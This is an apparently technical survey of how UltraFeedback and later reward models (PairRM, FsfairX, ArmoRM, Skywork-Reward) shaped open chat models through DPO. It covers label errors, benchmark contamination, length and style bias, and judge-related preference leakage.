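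*Helpful or Safe?* also scored the 500 pairs for safety alone. The safety scorer agreed with 45.2% of the labels, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. The paper interprets this as a sign that the labels favour helpfulness over safety. A figure so near 50% also fits a simpler explanation, that the labels contain little information about safety. Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include safety conversations, and for most prompts in such a collection neither answer is dangerous.

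### Zephyr and the models that followed

Tunstall and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. They ran SFT on about 200,000 UltraChat conversations generated by GPT-3.5, then three rounds of DPO on the binarized pairs. A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. The resulting model, Zephyr, scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark on which GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10. Llama 2 Chat, which was ten times larger and trained on Meta's costly human feedback, scored 6.86. Dong and colleagues call Zephyr the milestone that popularised DPO, and many open projects followed its recipe.

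One of these was Tülu 2, from the Allen Institute for AI. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2023) reports that Zephyr's settings worked unchanged on Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters, the largest anyone had trained with DPO at the time. The institute then reused Tülu 2's data and procedures for its own fully open model, as *OLMo* (2024) describes. Both papers give results before and after DPO. AlpacaEval is a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, and ToxiGen measures how often a model produces toxic text when prompted to.

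| Model | AlpacaEval wins, before and after DPO | Toxic answers, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 7B | 73.9% → 85.1% | 7.0% → 0.5% |
| Tülu 2 13B | 78.9% → 89.5% | 1.7% → 1.1% |
| Tülu 2 70B | 86.6% → 95.1% | 0.5% → 0.2% |
| OLMo 7B | 57.0% → 69.3% | 14.4% → 1.7% |

All four models moved in the same direction, but models trained on the same preference data can still behave very differently. Ivison and colleagues found that 64.0% of Zephyr's answers on the toxicity test were toxic, compared with 0.5% for the Tülu 2 model of the same size. The two models shared a preference dataset and DPO settings but had different base models and SFT examples. This matches the theory of training on a shared reward, in which each model keeps part of its original difference from the others.

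DPO on UltraFeedback also lowered the 70B Tülu 2 model's score on TydiQA, which tests question answering in many languages, from 53.6 to 35.8. Ivison and colleagues attribute the drop to training data that was almost entirely English, and expect that adding other languages at both training stages would help.

In a more controlled comparison, Djuhera and colleagues ran SFT on a Llama and a Qwen base model with the same examples, then DPO with the same settings on each of the five datasets. UltraFeedback raised Qwen's score on a test of following precise instructions from 68.1 to 75.7, while Llama's fell from 72.5 to 71.6. Across 14 benchmarks, it improved Llama by an average of 1.3 points and Qwen by 1.8. The newer preference mixture from Tülu 3 improved Llama by 3.9 and Qwen by 3.0, so by late 2025 UltraFeedback was no longer the strongest open choice for DPO.

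Researchers still kept using UltraFeedback as a standard test set for new methods. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) use the binarized version as one of three datasets in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. They call the original labels their "Human" baseline, although UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4. Readers who see only the results could mistake agreement with GPT-4 for agreement with people.

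A count of UltraFeedback's descendants based on model cards would be too low, because much of the reuse is indirect. The dataset influenced some chat models through reward models such as FsfairX. Other teams kept the prompts but used open reward models to label new answers, and Tülu 3 applied the same rating method to new data.

### Two defects that travelled with the data

Argilla, a data-annotation company, found the first defect while preparing to train a chat model called Notus. When its staff sorted the pairs by the chosen answer's score, they saw that some answers at the top had the maximum overall score of 10 but a highly negative critique. Argilla reported the error and narrowed it down to about 2,000 suspect examples.

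The pairs that Hugging Face released for Zephyr had the same mismatch. According to Argilla, they were based on the overall score from the critiques instead of the mean of the four ratings that the Zephyr paper describes. The faulty scores in the released pairs support this account, so Zephyr probably learned to prefer some answers that GPT-4 had judged very bad.

For Notus, Argilla rebuilt the pairs from the mean of the four ratings, which avoided the faulty scores. It then trained Zephyr's SFT model with Zephyr's recipe, so only the preference data differed.

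| Benchmark | Zephyr | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| AlpacaEval | 90.60 | 91.42 |
| ARC (science questions) | 62.03 | 64.59 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 61.07 | 63.03 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 12.74 | 15.16 |
| TruthfulQA | 57.45 | 54.37 |

Notus gained two or three points on the knowledge and mathematics tests. Its lead on AlpacaEval is smaller than the standard error of Zephyr's score, which Tunstall and colleagues give as about one point. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the repair, because Argilla switched between GPT-4's two kinds of score at the same time. The switch must account for most of the changes, since the new pairs had a different chosen answer for about half of the prompts and the 2,000 suspect examples are only about 3% of the dataset. Argilla left open which kind of score works better once the errors are gone.

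GPT-4's two scoring methods chose the same best answer about 50% of the time, compared with 25% for two random picks from four answers. GPT-4 was thus an inconsistent judge of which answer was best, yet the two chat models performed almost equally well on the chat benchmarks. DPO may depend less on which answer wins for each prompt than on features that good answers share across thousands of prompts.

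The second defect was that UltraFeedback included TruthfulQA, a benchmark on which many developers report results. Cui and colleagues had checked their prompts for overlap with only three chat test sets, and they advised users to check for other overlaps before training. TruthfulQA's 818 questions make up a little over 1% of UltraFeedback's prompts. The team also used the benchmark's reference answers to help GPT-4 judge honesty, so the ratings partly reflect those answers.

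Zephyr was trained before anyone reported either problem, and its paper includes a TruthfulQA score of 57.44 without a warning. Ivison and colleagues noticed the overlap after training Tülu 2 and left out TruthfulQA results for every model that had used UltraFeedback. Notus avoided the scoring error but was still trained on the TruthfulQA prompts, which Argilla said it would remove from later releases. *OLMo* omits Tülu 2's score after DPO because of the contamination, but reports that OLMo's own score rose from 41.2 to 52.0 after DPO. That rise is a fair result only if the team first removed the TruthfulQA questions from its copy of UltraFeedback.

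The TruthfulQA score alone doesn't show how much the overlap helped. In tests by Djuhera and colleagues, UltraFeedback raised Llama's score by 3.4 points, but a dataset of only programming tasks raised it by 9.3. Preference training can evidently improve the score even when the training data doesn't include the benchmark's questions.

### How much of the gain is length

The answers in UltraFeedback average 305 tokens, compared with 95 in Anthropic's helpfulness data. After DPO on UltraFeedback, the average AlpacaEval answer grew from 1,248 to 1,437 characters for the 7B Tülu 2 model and from 1,011 to 1,414 for the 70B model. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that language models used as judges may favour longer answers. If GPT-4 did so both when it labelled the data and when it judged the benchmark, some of the measured improvement could be due to length alone.

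Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested this possibility in *A Long Way to Go*, using three other datasets: human judgements of long answers (WebGPT), votes on technical questions (Stack) and synthetic comparisons of dialogue (RLCD). They trained Llama 7B models by reinforcement learning against a reward model, then grouped the answers by length and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. On WebGPT, almost none of the overall increase remained when they compared answers of similar length.

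They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The reward is highest at a target length L, 156 tokens for WebGPT, and falls as an answer gets shorter or longer. A simpler baseline was the longest of eight answers sampled from the SFT model. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models compared the results with ordinary answers from the SFT model.

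| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, SFT model → trained on reward model | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, trained on reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, trained on length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The formula did about as well as the learned reward on all three datasets, so these reward models contributed little that a crude rule could not. Length alone does not explain the annotators' preferences, though. On WebGPT, the model trained on the formula averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the model trained on the reward model, and nearly matched its win rate. Choosing the longest of eight answers gave an average of 141 tokens, but those answers lost slightly more often than they won. Training on the formula must therefore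 have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for diverging from the starting model prevented repetitive padding, so the model could lengthen its answers only by adding description. Without the penalty, the win rate on WebGPT fell to 53%.

Balancing the data by length is not an easy fix for length bias. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT pairs so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the reward model's scores stopped rising with length, but its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, balancing only reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.67 to 0.62.

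Published results for models trained on UltraFeedback suggest that longer answers improve scores only up to a point. Zephyr's answers on AlpacaEval averaged 2,721 characters, nearly twice the length of those from the 7B Tülu 2 model after DPO. In the evaluation by Ivison and colleagues, Zephyr won 86.3% of its comparisons, against 85.1% for Tülu 2. The models also differ in other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of length. AlpacaEval 2.0 later reduced the influence of length on its scores but still used a language model as the judge.

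### When the judge is related to the teacher

Developers of Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Notus trained their models on GPT-4's ratings and then reported scores from GPT-4. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies the resulting bias. The title refers to an LLM judge favouring a model because the judge is related to the LLM that generated that model's training data. The judge and the generator may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or they may belong to the same family.

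Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They used each set of answers for SFT on a fresh copy of a base model, which gave three "students" per base model. Each teacher then judged contests between the students. For one student and its teacher, the bias is

(own teacher's win rate − average win rate) / average win rate

where the average is over the two teachers whose students are competing. The leakage score is the mean of this value for the two students. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the rival 40%, the average is 50% and the leakage score is 20%.

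| Two teachers, each also a judge | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

In the symmetrical case, a score of 23.6% means that each judge picks its own student about 62% of the time. The measure detects only differences between judges, so two judges with identical preferences would score zero even if both favoured superficial features. The low scores in the last row therefore do not prove that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are unbiased.

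Much of the effect comes from style. In a rerun with a newer Gemini judge, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove distinctive style but keep the content. Removing formatting reduced leakage nearly as much. A small classifier could also identify which of the three teachers a student had learned from with 82.4% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing.

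These scores come from SFT, in which a student imitates its teacher's text. UltraFeedback is mainly used for DPO, where leakage was much smaller. Li and colleagues trained students on human-written examples, sampled two answers to each prompt, and used GPT-4o or Gemini only to choose between them. After DPO on these choices, the leakage score was 5.2%, which means a judge's own student got about 53% of the wins. Zephyr's SFT text came from GPT-3.5, an older model in the same family as its judge, and leakage between different series of one family averaged only 2.8%.

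GPT-4 also wrote some of the answers in UltraFeedback, so the dataset shares GPT-4's writing as well as its judgements. Four models drawn from 17 answered each prompt, so GPT-4's answers should appear for about 24% of prompts. The GPT models received the highest average scores on every criterion, so a model trained on the pairs also learns from GPT-4's own text marked as the better answer.

The effect on public rankings seems modest. Li and colleagues compared model rankings on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 as the judge, with those on LMArena, where people vote. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on ChatGPT conversations, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, and GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher.

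A check by Cui and colleagues points to a bias that AI judges from different companies may share. They had GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and three students judge the same 266 pairs of responses to see how often a chat model trained with UltraFeedback beat older OpenAI models.

| Source of the questions | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 83.9% | 95.1% | 78.5% |
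| Evol-Instruct | 57.1% | 59.6% | 68.1% |
| UltraChat | 61.0% | 73.5% | 46.3% |

On all three sets of questions, the two AI judges differed from people in the same direction, and on two of them Claude differed more than GPT-4 did. If GPT-4 favored models trained on its own data, that would not explain Claude's results. The sample is small, but replacing GPT-4 with another company's judge could still have left much of the same error in a benchmark.

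## PairRM, FsfairX and ArmoRM: open reward models used to label new data

UltraFeedback's answers came from 2023 models, and newer chat models often write better ones. In 2024 several teams therefore kept its prompts, generated new answers with their own models, and used a small public reward model instead of GPT-4 to compare them. PairRM, FsfairX and ArmoRM were popular choices. All three were trained partly on UltraFeedback, so GPT-4's ratings still influenced chat models that weren't trained on the original answers.

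### Sample, score, train

The current chat model generates several answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. DPO trains the chat model on these pairs, and the process repeats with the updated model.

Dong and colleagues, who built FsfairX for this purpose, ran the loop three times on a Llama 3 8B model. Each round used 20,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and four other public collections, with 16 answers per prompt. The model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 10.2% after SFT to 31.3%. Ordinary DPO on Nectar, a fixed public dataset, reached 22.5%. Training on fresh answers did better, but the two runs also used different prompts and labellers.

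A small reward model can improve a much larger chat model. Dong and colleagues conjecture that a reward model handles unfamiliar answers better than a chat model does, because judging an answer is easier than writing one.

Taking the best and worst of many answers also magnifies small biases in the scorer. Suppose scores and lengths both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.19. With two answers per prompt, the higher-scoring one will be longer by 0.21 standard deviations on average. With 16 answers, the best will be longer than the worst by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, because the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores grows from 1.13 to 3.53 standard deviations. The same happens with anything else that slightly raises the score, such as lists or a cheerful tone.

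### PairRM and three Mistral models

PairRM comes from *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023), a method for combining the answers of several language models. In that method, a ranking network discards the poor answers before another network merges the good ones. PairRM keeps the ranking idea and uses a DeBERTa network with only 0.4 billion parameters. It reads two answers together, whereas most reward models score each answer alone. According to LLM-Blender, this helps it pick up subtle differences. The drawback is that a full ranking takes many comparisons, 10 for 5 answers and 120 for 16.

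LLM-Blender trained PairRM on six public datasets, among them HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. Its model card calls them human-preference datasets, although UltraFeedback's labels are GPT-4's.

Snorkel AI, a data-labelling company, published an early example of the recipe at the start of 2024. It started with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a chat model already fine-tuned by its developer, and used 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts in each of three rounds. In each round, the model generated five answers per prompt, PairRM ranked them, and DPO trained the model to prefer the top answer to the bottom one. The final model scored 30.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, third on the leaderboard at the time. When PairRM also picked the best of 16 answers at test time, the score rose to 34.9%, behind only GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge.

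Snorkel AI warned that both the judge and PairRM might favour long answers. Dong and colleagues cite a length-controlled score of 26.4% for the same model, so length accounts for part of the result. Most of the improvement remains after correcting for length, since they list the original Mistral model at 17.1%.

Two research groups then combined UltraFeedback prompts and PairRM with new training objectives. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced SPPO in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. DPO records only which answer won. SPPO uses PairRM to estimate P(y), the probability that answer y would beat another answer from the current model, and trains towards

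log(new policy(y) / old policy(y)) = η × (P(y) − ½)

where η sets the size of the step. An answer that PairRM expects to win 80% of the time becomes more likely, one it expects to win 20% of the time becomes less likely, and an even match stays where it was.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the reference model from DPO. Their method scores an answer by its average log-probability per token,

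score(y) = (β / length of y) × log policy(y)

and trains the chosen answer to lead the rejected one by a fixed margin. Dividing by length stops the model from widening that lead merely by making the chosen answer longer. They used the method on several models, including the Mistral model that Snorkel AI and the SPPO team had started from. PairRM scored the answers at first, and ArmoRM replaced it in a later version.

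The three Mistral models share a starting point, a source of prompts and a scorer, and differ mainly in the training objective. A reader who knew only that each was trained on its own answers could easily mistake them for independent work.

### FsfairX and ArmoRM

FsfairX is a Bradley–Terry reward model built on Llama 3 8B Instruct and trained on ten public datasets. Dong and colleagues paired the four answers to each UltraFeedback prompt in every possible way, leaving out ties. This gave 340,025 pairs, about 40% of the 849,000 in the full training set. HH-RLHF supplied 14% and the first HelpSteer 4%. According to their table, GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 labelled 68% of all the pairs and people labelled the other 32%.

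On RewardBench, FsfairX scored 99.4% on ordinary chat, 87.8% on safety and 86.4% on reasoning, but only 65.1% on hard chat. A pairwise model that the same team trained on the same data scored 94.7% on reasoning and about the same as FsfairX elsewhere. The team still used FsfairX in the training loop, because scoring each answer once takes less compute than comparing pairs and because a length penalty is easy to subtract from a single score.

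ArmoRM followed within weeks from some of the same researchers and is described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). They froze the trained FsfairX network and added a layer that predicts 19 separate ratings. Five are UltraFeedback's ratings by GPT-4, five are HelpSteer's attributes, and the others cover safety, code and general quality. A small gating network weights each rating in the final score according to the prompt, so safety can count more for a dangerous request than for a recipe. The team also adjusted the ratings to remove their correlation with verbosity, but this does not correct other biases, such as social ones.

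| | PairRM | FsfairX | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | DeBERTa, 0.4 billion parameters | Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion | FsfairX's network, frozen, with new layers |
| Output | Relative score for two answers | One score per answer | 19 ratings, weighted into one score |
| UltraFeedback | One of six datasets | 40% of pairs | Five of 19 ratings, and through FsfairX |
| HH-RLHF | One of six datasets | 14% of pairs | Through FsfairX |
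| HelpSteer | Not used | 4% of pairs | Five of 19 ratings, and through FsfairX |

ArmoRM therefore learned from GPT-4's ratings twice, once through the network it started from and once directly. Switching from FsfairX to ArmoRM changes the weighting of the preference data more than the data itself. PairRM is less closely related, since it uses a different network and other training sets, but it was also trained on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF.

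### From GPT-4's ratings to a chat model

A typical SimPO model is trained on preferences that trace back to GPT-4's ratings. In 2023, GPT-4 rated answers from 17 models. FsfairX learned to predict which answers GPT-4 had rated higher, and ArmoRM reused its network and learned to predict the ratings themselves. A new chat model then answered the same prompts, ArmoRM chose among its answers, and training made the model write more like the chosen ones. This last step used no text written by GPT-4, but ArmoRM's choices still approximated GPT-4's judgement.

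The reward model was trained on rated answers to UltraFeedback's prompts, so when those prompts are reused, it can score new answers by close comparison with the rated ones. Its scores are probably closer to what GPT-4 would have given than they would be on unfamiliar prompts.

Dong and colleagues showed that changing only the reward model changes the resulting chat model. They repeated their training loop with UltraRM-13B, the reward model released by UltraFeedback's creators, and again with FsfairX's scores reduced by 0.001 points per character. If two answers have the same FsfairX score but one is 1,000 characters longer, this penalty puts the longer answer one point behind and cuts its expected chance of winning from 50% to 27%.

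| Scorer | Correlation of score with length | Answer length (FsfairX = 100) | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 0.06 | 100 | 31.3% | 29.1% |
| FsfairX with length penalty | not given | 58 | 38.1% | 22.1% |
| UltraRM-13B | 0.19 | 114 | 20.7% | 24.3% |

The chat model trained with UltraRM-13B, the reward model with the stronger bias toward length, gave longer answers than the one trained with FsfairX. Comparing finished models cannot provide this kind of causal evidence. Dong and colleagues suspect that FsfairX is less biased because three of its datasets (Capybara, OpenOrca and UltraInteract) have chosen answers that are shorter than the rejected ones. In UltraFeedback, the chosen answers average 280 tokens and the rejected ones 211. UltraRM-13B also has an older base model, so the data may not fully explain the difference.

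The loop also changed how the model formatted its answers. When asked what gremolata is, the model trained by ordinary DPO explained the garnish in one paragraph, while the model trained in the loop gave a numbered list of ingredients, some variations and instructions. Dong and colleagues found that the loop led to more bullet points, bold text and numbering in general, and they attribute part of the higher win rate to this formatting. They did not compare their model with others trained on the same reward model, so the experiment shows a shift in style but not how far two such models converge.

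### Five preference datasets under the same settings

A reward model can also check labels that already exist. Djuhera and colleagues used FsfairX this way in their audit of November 2025, alongside a training comparison of five open datasets:

- TuluDPO, the preference mixture from Tülu 3, which includes UltraFeedback.
- ORPO, a mixture of other public sets, many of them from Argilla.
- UltraFeedback.
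- HelpSteer2, turned into pairs by averaging its ratings.
- Code-Preference-Pairs, in which the rejected program is the accepted one with bugs inserted.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which both went through SFT on Tülu 3's examples before DPO. The averages cover 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction-following. UltraMix is the mixture the team later built from all five.

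| Training data | Size | Llama average | Qwen average | Llama on MATH | Llama on HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 50.1 | 56.6 | 12.1 | 57.9 |
| TuluDPO | 273,000 pairs | 54.0 | 59.6 | 22.7 | 67.2 |
| ORPO | 44,000 pairs | 52.1 | 58.5 | 20.4 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | over 60,000 prompts | 51.4 | 58.4 | 18.8 | 61.6 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,700 prompts | 50.4 | 57.0 | 14.9 | 59.2 |
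| Code-Preference-Pairs | 55,000 pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 | 15.1 | 70.7 |
| UltraMix | 190,000 pairs | 56.0 | 62.1 | 23.6 | 69.1 |

TuluDPO also ranked first among the original five datasets on each of six other open models the team tested. HelpSteer2 ranked low partly because it is small, and a language model rated 35% of its prompts as average or worse. The ranking also doesn't measure conversational quality, because none of the 14 benchmarks tests which of two chat answers a person would prefer. HelpSteer2 might do better on such a test.

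The same pairs could have quite different side effects on the two main models, even after identical SFT. Training on code alone cut Llama's score on ARC, a set of science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1, while Qwen's barely changed (59.2 to 59.6).

The datasets also resemble one another. Requests for information are the largest category of prompts in all four general sets, at 38% to 51%. Where TuluDPO and UltraFeedback contain the same prompt with different answers, Djuhera and colleagues found that the differences were mostly stylistic, and they suspect that related language models wrote both sets of answers.

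### How independent is FsfairX's check?

FsfairX's rankings agreed with only 70–80% of the labels in the four general datasets, but with more in the code dataset, where a missing feature or a syntax error shows which response is worse. Djuhera and colleagues conclude that wrongly ordered pairs are common and harmful.

That reading assumes FsfairX is right whenever it disagrees with the labels, but some of the disagreements are FsfairX's own errors. If the labels and FsfairX were each right on 85% of pairs and erred independently, they would agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of pairs. The published figures are therefore compatible with a mislabelling rate well under 20–30%.

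The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because FsfairX was trained on UltraFeedback. A reward model should agree with its training labels more often than with new ones, so agreement is probably inflated on UltraFeedback and on TuluDPO, which contains part of it. Where FsfairX has learned one of GPT-4's mistakes, such as rating confident wrong answers too highly, it will agree with the mistaken label. The check is therefore better at finding labels that are inconsistent with the rest of the data than at finding errors repeated throughout it.

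Djuhera and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with a Skywork reward model. On TuluDPO and ORPO, the differences in score between chosen and rejected answers had a broadly similar spread under both models, though Skywork's included more extreme values in both directions. They take this as support for choosing FsfairX, but the support is weak because two reward models can produce the same histogram while preferring the rejected answer in different pairs. They don't report how often the two models agree on individual pairs, and they did not run the comparison on UltraFeedback, where FsfairX's independence is most in doubt. Another group's finding of 73.0% agreement on a small UltraFeedback sample, also with a Skywork model, is more useful here.

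The best evidence for the check comes from training. When the team removed every pair where FsfairX's scores contradicted the label, the average score rose by 0.5 to 1.5 points for all five datasets on both Llama and Qwen. Most of these benchmarks have fixed answers or tests, so similar preferences in FsfairX and a judge cannot explain the gain. FsfairX evidently finds pairs that hurt training. The team did not run a control that removed an equal number of pairs at random, but random removal would not normally raise the average in all ten cases.

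A wide gap in scores was a poor guide to quality. On HelpSteer3, keeping only the pairs with the largest gaps lowered both models' results, while dropping the disputed pairs raised them. Recipes that pair the best answer with the worst favor large gaps, though the finding may not apply to answers that all come from one model.

### UltraMix

To build UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues kept pairs if Llama 3.3 70B judged the prompt well written and FsfairX scored the chosen answer above the rejected one. They also dropped the pairs whose chosen answers had the lowest FsfairX scores in each dataset. This first version, with 170,000 pairs, barely beat TuluDPO on Llama and did worse on code and instruction-following. The team then added 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code and 3,000 on information-seeking and reasoning, accepting slightly weaker prompts for the last group.

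The final mixture is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and beat it on all eight models, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Some of that margin may come from tuning to the benchmarks, because the team chose its additions after seeing results on them. FsfairX's scores were necessary for the gain but not sufficient. Llama scored 54.0 with TuluDPO, 52.9 with the mixture built without FsfairX's scores, and 51.7 with a mixture filtered by FsfairX alone.

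UltraMix draws 81% of its pairs from TuluDPO and only 4% directly from UltraFeedback, but nearly all of its pairs passed a filter that used FsfairX, a reward model trained on GPT-4's ratings. A developer who runs DPO on UltraMix is therefore influenced by those ratings without having to download FsfairX. It is unknown whether the filter also passes on a preference for length or lists, since the team tested accuracy but not style.

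## Skywork-Reward: biases traced from a public dataset to a reward model

ArmoRM's choices also became training data for later reward models, especially the Skywork-Reward series, which Skywork AI began releasing in 2024. The company published the preference pairs along with the first models, so outside researchers could look for the same biases in both.

### Eighty thousand pairs from public datasets

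Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, describe how they started from about 378,000 public pairs and kept 81,973.

| Source | Pairs kept | Who wrote the answers | Who chose between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | Llama 3 and 3.1 chat models | ArmoRM |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People and six language models | People |
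| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Eight language models | People |

The Magpie sets contain no human writing. A Llama chat model receives only the marker that opens a user's turn and continues it with a plausible question. Magpie then collects five answers to that question and pairs the ones ArmoRM scores highest and lowest. ArmoRM thus supplied 73% of Skywork's labels, and people supplied 17%. GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback influence the Skywork data through ArmoRM, even though UltraFeedback is not one of Skywork's sources.

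ArmoRM's scores also determined which Magpie pairs stayed. Liu and colleagues kept the top 30% of pairs on mathematics and on code and the top 10% of the rest, so half of the selected Magpie pairs are about mathematics. ArmoRM often rated answers from Llama 3 8B above those from the much stronger 70B models, so they subtracted small constants from the scores to correct this. They suspect that ArmoRM is less reliable on answers from larger models. ArmoRM may also have favoured the style of Llama 3 8B because it is built on that model.

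For safety, Liu and colleagues paired refusals with compliant answers from WildGuardMix. They marked the refusal as preferred for harmful requests and the compliant answer as preferred for harmless ones. Training on all the adversarial examples hurt general performance, so they kept only those that an earlier version of their reward model ranked correctly.

The team trained two reward models on the resulting data, one from Llama 3.1 8B and one from Gemma 2 27B. The models scored 92.5 and 93.8 on RewardBench, and the larger one took first place. The same base models scored 86.9 and 88.1 when trained on FsfairX's mixture, which is almost nine times larger. Most of the gain came from hard chat, where the Llama model's score rose from 67.3 to 87.3. Liu and colleagues also tried seven alternatives to the Bradley–Terry loss, and none beat it overall.

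### The overlap with RewardBench

While Liu and colleagues were writing their report, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 prompts in one Magpie set might overlap with the benchmark. Llama 3.1 405B had generated that set, and the team suspected that Meta had trained the model on the same prompts. A script that searches for runs of seven or more matching words found overlap in other datasets too.

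| Dataset | Prompts that match RewardBench |
|---|---|
| FsfairX's mixture | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 2,394 |
| Skywork data, version 0.1 | 5,402 |
| Skywork data, version 0.2 | 445 |

Version 0.2 removes the matching pairs from the affected Magpie set, leaving about 77,000 pairs in the dataset. After retraining on it, the Llama model's RewardBench score rose to 93.1 and the Gemma model's to 94.3, although removing leaked test questions should normally lower a score. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs conflicted with the benchmark's preferences. The overlap may also have given little advantage because Magpie paired the prompts with new answers, which do not indicate which of RewardBench's answers should win. The retraining also used a validation set to decide when to stop, so the change in data may not explain the whole gain.

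The improvement on RewardBench did not carry over to every other test. In results the Skywork team published a year later, the 8B model's score on RM-Bench, which tests resistance to style, fell from 71.8 with version 0.1 to 64.7 with version 0.2. When the wrong answer had the more impressive style, the version 0.2 Llama model picked the right one 49.3% of the time and the Gemma model 42.1%, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

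### Skywork-Reward-V2

For the second generation, described in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained on 26 million of them. More than 99% of the pairs contain prompts or answers written by language models, and over 95% are in English.

People took part only in the first stage, which covered fewer than a million pairs and began with version 0.2 of the older data. For each pair, a language model wrote guidelines on which qualities a good answer should have and how to judge them. Annotators followed these guidelines, used search engines and language models for help, and made the final choice. The team then trained a reward model, found the human-labelled pairs it got wrong, and collected similar pairs from the pool. Several language models were shown human-labelled examples and labelled the new pairs. The team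 repeated this cycle eight times.

The second stage filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs automatically. For one check, the team trained a reward model only on human-verified pairs. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with that model and with either the LLM judges or the best reward model from the first stage.

Human filtering helped most. In a test on one cycle, filtering by people raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1. The benefit of human work depended on the guidelines and tools annotators had. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, while those with the guidelines and tools raised it by 3.2.

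The guidelines came from models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, so even the human labels partly reflect those models' criteria for a good answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may miss minority preferences.

The best standard release, built on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the strongest earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The 8B model chose the correct answer in 86.5% of RM-Bench pairs where the wrong answer had the better style.

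### Who built on Skywork

The most extensive documented reuse is by developers of other reward models. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench were built, directly or indirectly, on a Skywork base model or used very similar training data. URM and QRM start from Skywork's models and change the training method, while INF-ORM and GRM reuse its data. Developers choosing from the leaderboard therefore had far fewer distinct options than it had entries.

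Researchers also use Skywork models to check the labels in other preference datasets, as Djuhera and colleagues and *Helpful or Safe?* did.

### Five biases, isolated by rewriting

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested four reward models trained on version 0.2 of the data, two from Skywork AI and two from the GRM series. They looked for biases towards five features: length, list structure, technical jargon, sycophancy (agreement with the user), and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

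To isolate a feature, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add it, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared these two rewrites rather than using the original answer. Because GPT-4o had produced both, side effects of rewriting should largely cancel out. They used 100 questions per feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from real users, while GPT-4o generated the sycophancy questions, which contained an opinion. Three people judged each pair. For vagueness, which required expertise in language research, the judges were three of the paper's authors.

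The team measured how often a reward model gave the higher score to the version with the feature, and how often its choice differed from the human majority. They then tried to correct each bias with further training. The last two columns show the effect of that training in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Reward models choose it | People choose it | Change in reward models' choices | Change in disagreement with people |
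|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
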